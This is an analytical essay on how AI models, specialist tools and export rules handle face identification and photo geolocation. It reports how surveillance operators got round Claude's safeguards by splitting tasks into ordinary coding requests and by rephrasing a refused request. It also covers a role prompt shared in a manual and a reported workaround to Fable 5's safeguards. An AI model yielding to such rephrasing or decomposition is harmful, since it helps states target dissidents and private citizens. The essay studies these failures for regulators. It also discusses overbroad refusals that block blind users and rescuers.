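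Refusing every request to identify a face probably hurts blind users most, since they may want to know which colleague has just walked in. A reporter trying to identify a soldier in footage of a killing, or a rescue worker with an unconscious patient and no documents, would also have a good reason to ask. The refusal blocks all of them along with stalkers. Meta handles this better on its glasses by banning identification in general but considering accessibility apps for approval. A narrower design could let a blind person store the faces of friends who have agreed to it. With an index of 50 people, false matches would be rare, and the app couldn't identify anyone outside the index.

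If a model refuses only to identify people by their faces, an ordinary user can still get a name from name badges, numbered shirts and other clues in the photo. A model that refuses to identify anyone in a picture by any means can't name the people in a news photo for a caption, or tell someone who can't see a poster who is on it. Developers should say which restriction they mean.

Most requests to work out where a picture was taken are harmless, such as those from people curious about a holiday photo or playing GeoGuessr. Journalists use the same skill to check whether a video of an air strike shows the town it is claimed to show, and a rescue service might use it to find a lost hiker from a photo sent before the phone died. Some of these people need a precise answer quickly, so a refusal could do more than inconvenience them.

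How many innocent users a general refusal blocks for each stalker it stops depends on how rare the dangerous requests are, which nobody outside the companies knows. Suppose 100 of every million requests come from stalkers. A filter that caught 90% of them and wrongly blocked 1% of everyone else would stop 90 stalkers and about 10,000 innocent users, or roughly 110 innocent users per stalker. A regulator might well accept this if the innocent users were all playing a game, since being stalked is so much worse than losing a round. The choice is harder if some of them are looking for the hiker. These accuracy figures are also optimistic, because the photo and the question often contain nothing that separates the two groups.

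The strongest argument against the current permissive approach is that revealing someone's location can be as dangerous as revealing their name. A woman who has moved away from a violent partner could be found from a photo of her new street. The partner already knows her name, so a company that refuses to identify private people in images does not protect her from the partner if it still answers a question about where she lives.

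A model could name only the city when the photo shows the inside of a home or when the conversation is about finding a particular person, and still give the exact spot for a mountain path or a bombed bridge. Graylark made a similar distinction with GeoSpy, whose free version gave an area of a few square miles while police got addresses. Users could get around this limit by cropping the photo or lying about it. Even so, it would hinder the least determined stalkers with little inconvenience to anyone else, which makes it more attractive than a complete refusal.

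### How the safeguards performed

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report is unusual in describing failures of the company's own safeguards. Anthropic found that Claude refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but that its safeguards let through many of their requests for surveillance software. This isn't very surprising, because the purpose of a request to profile a named dissident is obvious, while a request to fix a browser extension or speed up a database query looks like ordinary programming. Safeguards that look for a harmful purpose in a single message will miss harmful work that someone has divided into ordinary tasks.

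Explicit requests succeeded in other cases. Claude refused to produce a weekly report for a Chinese police operation on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest. After the user rephrased the request, Claude gave guidance that named ten private citizens for officials to put under control, with categories such as coercive questioning and close monitoring. In another of these operations, Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention. One security bureau put its method in a manual, including a prompt that told Claude to act as an intelligence analyst for the state, so colleagues didn't have to find the wording themselves.

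Some refusals seem to have held. Claude turned down several requests from the operator trying to recruit informants in Syria, who wanted help with covert interrogation and large numbers of fake personas. It still drafted the recruitment messages, so the refusals limited its help without ending the operation. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" in the Chinese police cases. It doesn't report how many requests of each kind Claude refused, so the cases can show what went wrong but can't be used to calculate a refusal rate for the second check.

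Anthropic banned the accounts in all of these cases, which shows that monitoring can catch what refusals miss. But the bans came after the users had done much of their work, and Anthropic also has to keep banned users from returning. The Iranian units had 16 accounts between them, even though Anthropic's rules on supported regions should have kept them out. Companies can help each other find repeat offenders. OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about one on OpenAI's platform, which led Anthropic to an account that was mass-producing fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics.

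A ban can also send a user elsewhere. Jacob Klein of Anthropic told Axios (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*) that the company had seen actors move to open-source models once its safeguards or enforcement created too much friction, but he gave no numbers. Bans still have some use, since a user who changes models may lose time and get worse results, but closing an account is poor evidence that the operation has stopped.

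### Identity checks

Most developers ask little about who a user is. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) allow people to use Grok without logging in where that option is available. The company can't effectively ban someone without an account, and it has much less information for linking that person's requests from one day to the next. Grok inside the social network X falls under X's own terms, so a tester would have to check the same model twice.

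Anthropic has moved the other way. IT Question Answer's *Anthropic Updates Privacy Policy to Allow Identity Verification for Claude Users*, republished from The Register, reported that from 8 July 2026 Anthropic may ask consumer users to prove their identity in certain situations, which it didn't specify. This could make bans harder to evade. But people may have to hand over an official document to ask a chatbot about something private, and journalists and dissidents have more reason than most to avoid that.

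Even a thorough identity check verifies only the account holder. In one of the criminal cases in the threat report, hackers stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Their requests would have appeared to come from a legitimate customer. Specialist vendors have the same weakness if an officer shares a Clearview login, but a key that programs use automatically is easier to steal, and its theft is harder to notice.

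### Model developers adopt customer vetting

Developers have gone further in cybersecurity, where they now vet customers much as specialist vendors do. In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) judged from public evidence that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Holding back a model with such a lead gives defenders some time before other developers catch up.

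On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, safeguards send some requests to a weaker model. For requests that worry the company, users get lower-quality help instead of a refusal. This makes capability tests harder to interpret, because a tester may be scoring the weaker model on the questions that matter most. A fair test would record which model answered each question.

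Some developers adjust their safeguards for users with a legitimate need. Eligible users can apply through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI has a trusted-access programme for security work, and its general policy also allows exceptions for particular partners. OpenAI considers who the partner is, the proposed use, the partner's own safeguards and its commitment to comply, and an approval covers only that partner, use and set of conditions. This is closer to real customer vetting than Clearview's practice of checking that the buyer is a government agency.

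OpenAI reviewed apps and required developers to register them until November 2022, when it switched to automated and manual monitoring, according to the changelog in its policy. Interviewing each of its hundreds of millions of users would be impractical. Its new approvals apply to a few kinds of use, which since 20 November 2026 have included police work and services that resell access to its models.

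The general-purpose model's developer therefore now vets users as the specialist vendor does, and faces the same problems. Someone has to decide which security researchers are genuine, and a small company or an independent researcher will find it harder to qualify than a large bank. An approved user can still misuse the tool. But unlike a specialist vendor, the developer can keep the ordinary model open to everyone and vet people only for the riskiest work.

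The threat report includes only one case of misuse of Fable or Mythos-class models, which was illicit distillation (training another model on their answers). This is a mildly encouraging sign for the new safeguards, but Fable 5 had been public for less than three months when the reporting period ended.

Anthropic's verification programmes cover security and life sciences, so they don't help a mountain rescue team that needs a photo located or a blind person who needs a face named. If developers ever restrict precise geolocation, they should first set up a verification programme for people who need it. Rescue services and established newsrooms would be fairly easy to verify. Freelance reporters and volunteer investigators, who do a good deal of geolocation work, would be much harder to verify.

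### Where refusals stop working

The developer of an open-weight model can still train it to refuse, but a user who has the files can retrain it to stop refusing. The developer's written policy still applies as a licence condition. Meta's rules for its open-weight Llama 4 models, reproduced in the software licence database ScanCode LicenseDB, prohibit users from inferring private information about people, including their identity, without a legal right to do so. Meta could sue someone who broke this rule, but it has no way of detecting the violation as it happens.

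The gap matters most for geolocation. Kimi K3, for example, located nearly as many of Anthropic's test photos to within a kilometre as Claude Opus 5 did, so a determined user refused by a hosted model could switch to something almost as good. The gap matters less for naming faces, because someone refused by ChatGPT would do better with PimEyes than with an open model.

Running a large open-weight model takes expensive hardware, so many people rent access from a hosting company instead. A host can filter requests and ban customers just as OpenAI can. Regulators should check the hosts' rules too, because a user who is unwilling to buy a server can do only what the most permissive host allows. An intelligence service with its own machines, like Mali's, doesn't have that limit.

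## Estimating what the specialist's restriction still prevents

Restricting a specialist tool never stopped all misuse, even when the public had nothing comparable. Vetting kept out strangers, such as the GeoSpy users who had asked for help finding particular women, but some of the police officers it let in misused their access. To estimate how much protection general-purpose models have removed, a regulator first needs a rough idea of how much vetting provided.

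### Who got through the vetting

The Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office and the Los Angeles Police Department are the first forces known to have bought GeoSpy. 404 Media's *Cops Are Buying ‘GeoSpy’, an AI That Geolocates Photos in Seconds* (2026) draws on internal police emails, including one in which the Miami-Dade office wrote that its Cyber Crimes Bureau was piloting the tool and that early tests showed "promise for developing investigative leads".

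In October 2024, an official in Los Angeles's Robbery-Homicide division asked Graylark for a single licence. Graylark then charged $5,000 a year per user for 350 searches, or about $14 a search, according to 404 Media. Its founder, Daniel Heinen, later told the publication Indicator that it was "not my job to play the ethics game" and that elected officials would eventually work it out. That leaves police forces and lawmakers to decide what an approved officer may search for.

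No case of police misusing GeoSpy seems to have become public, but few forces have had it for long. Cooper Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, who has tried GeoSpy, called it "a powerful tool for stalking or other misuse by police".

Smalley's *Indiana cop who used Clearview AI facial recognition tech for personal reasons resigns* describes an Evansville officer who searched for people unconnected with his work. Clearview requires officers to enter a case number, so he entered a real one from an unrelated incident, according to FindBiometrics' *Indiana Cop Used Clearview AI to Perform Searches Unrelated to Casework*. The department caught him only because it audited usage while renewing its subscription. He had run far more searches than his work could account for, and his pictures didn't look like the CCTV stills that officers usually upload.

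Vetting can also fail when an approved user runs a search for someone else. New York police may use face recognition only to search arrest and parole photos. Biometric Update's *Unlawful use of facial recognition by police erodes public trust in biometrics* reported that they got around this by having a fire marshal run a Clearview search on a student protester, which returned pictures of him at his high school formal, in a school play and at his graduation. Biometric Update's *NYPD not true blue when it comes to facial recognition transparency* reported that journalists had earlier found about 11,000 Clearview searches by the department, including some by officers outside the authorised team. Some officers had put the app on their own phones, against the rules.

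The problem extends beyond face search. Scripps News' *Kentucky officer accused of using police cameras to track ex over 2,000 times* (2026) reported the arrest of an officer who allegedly used licence plate cameras to follow his former girlfriend.

These are only the cases that came to light, so they can't be used to estimate the rate of misuse. The Evansville officer stood out because he searched so much. An officer who looked up one person a month under a plausible case number would probably have passed the same audit. Still, vetting and a search log together kept most of the public out and gave a department some chance of catching insiders who misused the tool.

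### Subtracting the alternatives

The residual effect of a restriction concerns the people it keeps out. It can be written as a subtraction:

residual effect = S − A

S is the success rate an excluded user would have with the restricted tool. A is the best success rate the same user can reach without it. A general-purpose model helps only if it answers and the answer is right, so its contribution is

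(1 − refusal rate) × accuracy

and A is the highest such figure among all the alternatives open to the user.

The accuracy figures for geolocation come from Anthropic's test on Flickr photos. The best closed model, Claude Mythos Preview, placed 23.7% of photos within 1 km of their true location, and Kimi K3, the open-weight model, placed 16.7%. Kimi K3's refusal rate is set to zero because users can train its refusals away. Nobody outside Graylark knows S for GeoSpy, so the table uses two hypothetical values, 20% and 50%.

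| Closed model's refusal rate | Closed model's success rate | A | Residual effect if S is 20% | Residual effect if S is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.7% | 23.7% | none | 26.3 points |
| 15% | 20.1% | 20.1% | none | 29.9 points |
| 30% | 16.6% | 16.7% (open model) | 3.3 points | 33.3 points |
| 90% | 2.4% | 16.7% (open model) | 3.3 points | 33.3 points |

When the closed model refuses more than about 30% of requests (1 − 16.7/23.7), the excluded user does better with the open model, Kimi K3. Stricter refusals beyond that point change nothing on this measure.

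The threshold may be lower in practice, because Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations and most people could never have used it. With Claude Opus 5, which placed 18.0% of the photos within 1 km, the open model becomes the better option at a refusal rate of about 7%.

S matters much more than the refusal rate. If GeoSpy succeeds 20% of the time, its restriction prevents at most about three successes per hundred attempts. If it succeeds 50% of the time, the restriction prevents between 26 and 33, depending on the refusal rate. A regulator deciding whether Graylark's vetting is worth keeping should therefore ask Graylark for test results before raising refusals with OpenAI.

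The estimate also depends on how much precision the harm requires. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, Gemini 3.8 Flash placed only 0.4% of street scenes within 100 metres of their true location. If the harm depends on finding a particular house, A is close to zero, and the restriction still prevents nearly everything Raven can do.

Subtracting A from S is better than dividing one by the other. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that increases in risk should be stated in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. If a tool works 2% of the time and has no substitute, a ratio would show its restriction as 100% effective, although the restriction would prevent only two successes in a hundred attempts.

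### What the subtraction assumes

The table assumes that users ask once. If they make ten independent attempts, the closed model has to refuse about 89% of requests, instead of 30%, before Kimi K3 becomes the better choice. A developer that refuses half of requests would then still give a persistent user most of what the model can do.

The estimate also assumes that S and A are measured on the same photos. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested 25 models on four sets of images. The models did poorly on ordinary street scenes but reached 61% accuracy on pictures resembling social media posts. An A that high would exceed both hypothetical values of S, so the restriction would appear to prevent nothing. A vendor that measured S on hard photos and A on easy ones could underestimate what its restriction prevents,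 and the reverse could lead it to overestimate.

The subtraction also assumes that bad actors know about the general-purpose model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both it and the specialist tool. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined a related claim by AI companies, that weakening their own safeguards does no harm once a rival sells an equally capable model with weaker ones. They found that the claim holds for misuse only under the same conditions.

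The estimate depends most on how many excluded users know about an alternative and switch to it. Suppose the closed model refuses 90% of requests and only a third of excluded users would bother to find and run Kimi K3. The rest stay with the closed model and succeed 2.4% of the time, so the average success rate is about 7%. If the closed model refused only 30% of requests, the average would be nearly 17%. Refusals beyond the 30% threshold therefore protect people from stalkers who won't switch, and many stalkers are presumably neither programmers nor very patient. Those refusals offer less protection against a state security service, as the Malian case showed.

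Using two models together has the opposite effect. If Mythos Preview and Kimi K3 never succeeded on the same photo, a user who had both and could tell which answer to believe could in theory get 40.4% of photos right. The models' successes probably overlap a good deal, since both do better on photos with clear signs and well-known places.

All the figures also apply only to a particular date. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. If Kimi K3's successor matches Mythos Preview, the refusal threshold falls to zero and A rises to 23.7%. A hosted model can get worse or be withdrawn, as o4-mini was from ChatGPT, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so the part of A that comes from open models never falls.

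### The same subtraction for face search

Suppose Clearview's index covers 60% of the people an excluded user might look for, and Clearview recognises 95% of those. Its success rate, S, is then 57%. A general model has no index of faces and is too inaccurate to search a large one, so its success rate, A, is close to zero. Clearview's restriction would therefore prevent nearly all of the 57 successes in every hundred searches.

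If PimEyes covered 40% of the same people and matched them equally well, A would be 38% and the residual effect would drop to 19 points. These coverage figures are invented, and neither company's real coverage of ordinary people seems to be public. But once the user can use PimEyes, the refusal rate of ChatGPT or Claude doesn't affect the calculation, and their developers' strict rules on naming faces do little to protect anyone whose photos PimEyes has indexed.

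The average hides large differences between people. For someone who has opted out of PimEyes and similar engines, A falls towards zero. If Clearview still holds their photos, S for that person is the 95% recognition rate, so the restriction lowers the chance of identification by about 95 percentage points. Joseph Cox, whom the Harvard students' glasses couldn't identify, is roughly in this position. When the person searching can persuade a fire marshal or a friendly officer to run the search, A equals S and the restriction prevents nothing.

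### What a success rate leaves out

The effect of GeoSpy's restriction depends on how many photos a user can afford to check, as well as the success rate per photo. At Graylark's 2024 price, $5,000 bought 350 GeoSpy searches a year. Shi and colleagues paid 17 cents a photo to run Gemini 3 Flash with their prompts, so $5,000 would cover about 29,000 photos. If GeoSpy were right half the time, it would correctly locate 175 photos a year. Gemini, at 25.7%, would correctly locate about 7,500, though its rate was measured on a different set of photos. A police force with one important picture should prefer GeoSpy, but someone building a database of people's movements would do much better with Gemini, and GeoSpy's restriction would hardly hinder them.

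Reliability matters because the subtraction counts a wrong answer the same as no answer. Quintin found GeoSpy not very accurate in his own tests. A user who trusts a wrong answer may turn up at an uninvolved person's house, so a general model with a high A can also cause harm when it fails. A specialist tool that returns no answer when its index has no match could have the same success rate and be much safer.

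The value of search logs is harder to measure. An excluded user who turns to a hosted model leaves a record that investigators may later be able to obtain, unlike one who runs an open-weight model at home. This gives developers a reason to be careful about refusing beyond the threshold, because additional refusals send some users to a model that is almost as good and that nobody can monitor. But a hosted model that rarely refuses would help the same people directly, and its developer would have to notice them and act in time. Anthropic often banned users after much of their work was finished.

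Restrictions can also deter people from trying, but the subtraction covers only those who try. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse an open version of GeoSpy that worked half the time, but only 200 of them would bother to set up Kimi K3. Successful misuses would fall from 500 to about 33, so the restriction would prevent 467. Applying the 33.3-point residual effect to all 1,000 people gives only 333. The Evansville case is a reason for some caution about deterrence, because the officer knew that Clearview asked for a case number and went ahead anyway.

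Delay has some value even when a restriction is bound to fail. Graylark closed its public site three months before people discovered what o3 could do. Photo-sharing sites, domestic violence shelters and the police could in principle have used those months to warn people that a photo without GPS data can still reveal where it was taken, although Privacy International found that few people know this even now. Whether delay is a good enough reason for a rule is part of deciding what to regulate.

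### Marginal risk

The subtraction is a small version of a method researchers developed for open-weight models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that releasing a model's files should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. Similarly, the residual effect of a restriction is the marginal risk of lifting it.

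Their framework has six steps, and the subtraction covers mainly the fourth. Applied to the two specialist tools, they look like this:

| Step | Opening GeoSpy to everyone | Opening Clearview to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | A violent former partner wants a street from a photo | A stranger wants a name from a snapshot |
| 2. Existing risk | General models can already find the neighbourhood in some photos | PimEyes already searches for anyone who pays |
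| 3. Existing defences | Few refusals by general models; some monitoring | Opt-outs, consent laws, refusals to name faces |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | Probably largest for single addresses; S unknown | Largest for people whom PimEyes doesn't cover |
| 5. Ease of new defences | People can crop backgrounds and post after leaving; old photos stay online | Regulators could act against public search engines; people can't change their faces |
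| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | No independent test against current general models | Real coverage of both indexes unknown |

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They judged that open models added considerable risk for faked sexual images, because users could adapt a model to a particular person and run it on a phone, but little for automated searches for software flaws, where attackers already had other tools. Estimates of marginal risk go out of date as models improve. The judgement about software flaws dates from February 2024, and by April 2026 Anthropic was holding back a model because it was so good at exploiting such flaws.

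Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework doesn't weigh benefits against risks, can't account for dangers nobody has thought of, and doesn't get companies to coordinate. Because it doesn't weigh benefits, the table above leaves out users such as a mountain rescue team that could use GeoSpy.

A deeper objection is that nobody judges the total increase. Suppose a regulator lets a vendor open its tool to the public whenever doing so raises A by no more than three points. The first vendor raises A from 16.7% to 19.7%, and the second starts from there. After ten such decisions, anyone with an account can place 46.7% of photos within 1 km, even though each decision stayed within the limit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, calls this "risk creep" in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025).

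The blog post *Marginal risk is BS* argues that a company can shrink the marginal risk of each release by releasing more often in smaller steps, and that ten companies each adding 1% a month together add 10%. It adds that a laboratory's careless biosecurity isn't excused by another laboratory being equally careless. Likewise, a low residual effect might show that Graylark's vetting achieves little, but it wouldn't make selling to a known stalker acceptable.

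A commenter on the post gave a partial answer using an extreme example. If three developers each had an 80% chance of building a catastrophic AI system and a 10% chance of making it safe, the overall risk would be about 89%, compared with 86% for two developers. The third developer adds less than three percentage points because most of the risk comes from the first two. Substitutes for restricted tools probably follow a similar pattern. PimEyes weakened Clearview's restriction far more than a second public face search engine with the same photos would, so regulators should pay most attention to the first open substitute.

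Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, but they criticize companies that use their competitors' latest models as the baseline. A fixed baseline, such as the technology available in 2023, would show the accumulated increase in risk. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a company sticking to an old standard may fall behind less careful rivals, and that the world also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. According to the forum, in June 2025 Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessment of a model's risk, while Meta and Microsoft compared their models with what was already available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least state which baseline they use, which many of their safety policies had left unclear.

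A regulator can use both baselines because they help with different decisions. S minus today's A shows whether Graylark's vetting still protects anyone, which a vendor or its regulator needs to know when deciding whether to keep it. Today's A minus the A of a fixed earlier date shows how much easier it has become for a stranger to find someone. If the best public tool placed 10% of photos within 1 km in 2023, the increase since then would be 13.7 points, although Mythos Preview beat Mythos 5 by only 0.6 of a point. No single vendor or developer has much reason to calculate the increase since 2023, so a public body would have to do it, with the same photos and the same kind of user each time.

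## Reading the export rules

An export licence can depend on what a company is selling, how the buyer plans to use it, or who the buyer is. When a general-purpose model matches a restricted specialist tool, it weakens the first kind of rule most, because officials write those rules around features of specialist products that general-purpose models seldom have. Rules about uses and buyers are less affected. All three kinds depend on something crossing a border, though, and lawyers disagree about whether a foreigner who types a question into an American company's model has received an export.

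### Rules on listed items

For a listed-item rule, officials write a technical description and require a licence for anything that fits it. The American example nearest to photo geolocation is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020). The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports of civilian goods with military uses. Its rule covers software specially designed for training a neural network to analyse geospatial imagery, such as satellite pictures. To fall under the rule, the software must do all of the following:

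1. give users a graphical interface in which they pick out examples of an object, such as a vehicle or a house, and examples of other things
2. even out the scale, colour and rotation of the examples
3. train a deep convolutional neural network, a common type of image-recognition network, on the examples
4. use the trained network to find the object in new imagery by matching rotational patterns.

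Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada, and the bureau decided each application case by case.

GeoSpy almost certainly falls outside this description, because its users don't train anything. A multimodal model falls outside too, even if it can find lorries in a satellite picture when someone asks. An American company would need a licence to export the older, more laborious software to a foreign analyst, who might get a similar result from a model that the rule doesn't cover.

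The bureau meant the control to be temporary. Software in this category loses its listing after a year unless the bureau extends it or moves it to a permanent entry. Software that loses its listing becomes EAR99, the label for items that the export regulations cover but don't list, which most foreign buyers can receive without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) extended the control again, through 5 January 2023 according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Extended for Geospatial Imagery Software*. A copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile still included the entry in June 2026, but that doesn't prove the control was in force, because the same table included an epoxy whose control was due to end in 2016. A vendor has to check the expiry date beside the entry.

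### The "specially designed" test

Many listed-item rules apply only to products "specially designed" for a particular function. The Bureau of Industry and Security adopted its current definition of the term in 2013, partly to align its rules with the State Department's rules on military goods (Federal Register, 2013). The definition first catches a broad group of products and then releases some of them. According to the bureau's *Specially Designed FAQs*, the first part applies to software that an entry describes by its function. This part catches a product if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function in the entry.

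The export rules usually don't cover a general-purpose model, because its developer trained it on a vast mixture of text and images, and its skill with satellite pictures is one result among thousands. The developer therefore doesn't usually need the release for general-purpose products, which is narrower than it sounds. The State Department's version, in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, exempts software only if its makers didn't have a particular product, such as a fighter jet, or type of product in mind when they developed it. They must prove this with documents from the time of development.

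The answer could change if a developer gave a model extra training to find vehicles in satellite imagery for a military customer. The developer's planning documents would then be evidence of what it designed the model to do. Without the extra training, the same model might do nearly as well and stay outside the rule. A test based on design could therefore miss a model that is dangerous because of what it can do.

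The Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum where about 40 countries agree on common control lists, has a similar entry on intrusion software, which gets past a device's defences to extract data or change how programs run. The entry covers systems for creating, delivering or controlling such software, but not the software itself. Members agreed on the entry in 2013 and in 2017 exempted work such as reporting flaws and responding to attacks. The Bureau of Industry and Security added it to American rules in October 2021, after industry had objected to an earlier draft. A general model that writes an attack isn't specially designed for that purpose, but an attack platform that someone builds with its help could be.

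Crime-control items are a separate group on the American list, mostly police equipment such as fingerprint analysers and polygraphs. In July 2024 the bureau proposed adding certain face recognition systems designed for mass surveillance. A company selling face search abroad should check whether that proposal became a rule. Public engines such as PimEyes would weaken such a listing much more than general models would.

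In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress declared that controls by one country alone are generally less effective when the item is widely available from foreign sources. Kimi K3 is a foreign model that can geolocate photos and that anyone can download, so an American export control on photo geolocation software would mostly restrict access to the precision that Kimi K3 lacks.

### Rules on end use

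Article 5 of EU Regulation 2021/821 covers cyber-surveillance items that aren't on the EU's export control list. Exporting one requires an authorisation if the national authority has told the exporter that the item may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter that discovers such an intention through its own checks must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require an authorisation.

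The European Commission (2024) published guidelines on these duties in October 2024. They aren't binding (Hughes Hubbard, *EU Commission Publishes New Guidelines on Scope of Catch All Controls*), and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) found that they mainly explain when an exporter should alert the authority. In *Guidelines on the Export of Cyber-surveillance Items Under Article 5*, Helder, Klaui and colleagues (2024) at the law firm Akin Gump write that exporters must review each transaction for possible misuse, assess the parties involved and plan how to limit harm. Marketing that stresses a product's covert abilities is a warning sign.

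WorldECR (2024), a trade-law publication, quoted the Commission's position that face recognition has many legitimate uses, but that products that can "monitor or analyse stored video images" could count as cyber-surveillance items. Software that looks for one person in a city's recorded CCTV would therefore be a strong candidate, though software that unlocks a phone would be an unlikely one. A tool that searches photos from the web, like Clearview's, doesn't analyse video, but it still has a good chance of qualifying because the regulation's definition extends to covert surveillance by analysing data from information systems.

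That definition also contains the words "specially designed", which the Commission reads to mean that covert surveillance must have been the main purpose of the design, though the product may have other uses. A capability match therefore weakens Article 5 too, but less than it weakens a list. If a European company sold Mali's intelligence service a finished platform like Lakana 360, the authority could demand a licence even if no list covered the platform. Article 5 probably wouldn't apply if the company sold a general-purpose model instead, even if both sides knew what the service planned to build with it.

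### Rules on named end users

The US Entity List names foreign organisations that can't receive some or all goods covered by US export rules without a licence. Exporters can need a licence even for ordinary items that the rules don't otherwise restrict. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) added 28 Chinese organisations over abuses against Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang. They included SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, which make face recognition software, and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. The law firm Baker McKenzie thought this was the first time the bureau had listed companies over human rights accusations that didn't otherwise involve goods covered by US export rules.

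These listings restrict what the companies can buy. They can make American chips, software and components harder for SenseTime to get, but they don't stop it selling face recognition to a police force in a third country. A general model that recognises faces badly has no effect on that access, and even a good one wouldn't replace the chips. Of the three designs, this one is the least affected when a general model matches a specialist tool.

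A listed company can evade end-user controls by buying through a subsidiary that isn't on the list. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the controls to certain companies at least 50% owned by listed organisations, but soon suspended the change. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the suspension in place until 10 January 2027. Until then, a vendor that checks only the buyer's own name may comply with the rule while still supplying a listed company through its subsidiary.

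### Using a model and receiving its files

Sending a model's files abroad is an export. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as one, known as a deemed export. Remote use is harder to classify. A user in Nairobi who uploads a photo to ChatGPT receives a few sentences about where it might have been taken, but the model stays on the company's servers.

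Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026) argues that this exchange probably doesn't count as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) tied an export of this kind to a "release" that reveals the technology. Potential access isn't enough, and the bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The user of a hosted model never sees its weights (the numbers that make it work) or its source code.

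The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory might gradually obtain the technology through distillation, which means training its own model on the answers. The essay compares this with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The bureau doesn't treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though people can reverse-engineer it. The comparison is persuasive for ordinary users, but weaker for a company that opens thousands of accounts to copy a model.

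The essay also discusses a different theory, suggested by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, that a single answer might be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to make a listed item. If a user abroad has a model write software with all four features in the geospatial rule, the listed product is made abroad and never crosses a border. On Rozenshtein's theory, the instructions and code in the model's answers could themselves be the export.

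### The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a licence to export, re-export or domestically transfer Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that the order covered all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. The company disabled both models for every customer. A service with hundreds of millions of users can't quickly tell which of them are foreign nationals if it has never asked most of them for proof of nationality.

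The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the bureau uses to tell one company that a particular transaction now needs a licence. It named two products, as a listed-item rule would, but it relied on a regulation about military intelligence uses in certain countries. Despite that regulation's limited scope, the letter applied to foreigners from every country. According to Harvard Law Review, it didn't explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called it the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

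Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed on to officials an Amazon researcher's account of a way around Fable 5's safeguards that might help attackers. Anthropic replied with a capability-match argument, saying that the technique had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any workaround. If that is right, this evidence doesn't show that blocking Fable 5 kept any capability from attackers.

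But a match on a few simple flaws shows only that the models are equal on simple flaws, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the conclusion. It had itself held back an earlier Mythos model in April because of that model's hacking ability. A US official gave Axios a different reason for the order, saying it would keep the model locked down for a few weeks while the government strengthened its own defences. A match between models on old flaws is not evidence against that case for delay.

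The government withdrew the order on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said a licence was "no longer required", including for deemed exports, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to conditions that included proactively detecting and dealing with security problems. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. A customer, Legion Legaltech, had sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that using a hosted model isn't a release of its technology. The withdrawal didn't settle that question, so a developer can't be sure the government won't send such a letter again.

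### The control on model weights, and open weights

For a few months the United States had a listed-item rule for models themselves. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* created an entry, 4E091, for the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, as Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* explains. Because the entry relied on the amount of computing used in training, it could cover a general-purpose model regardless of what it was designed to do.

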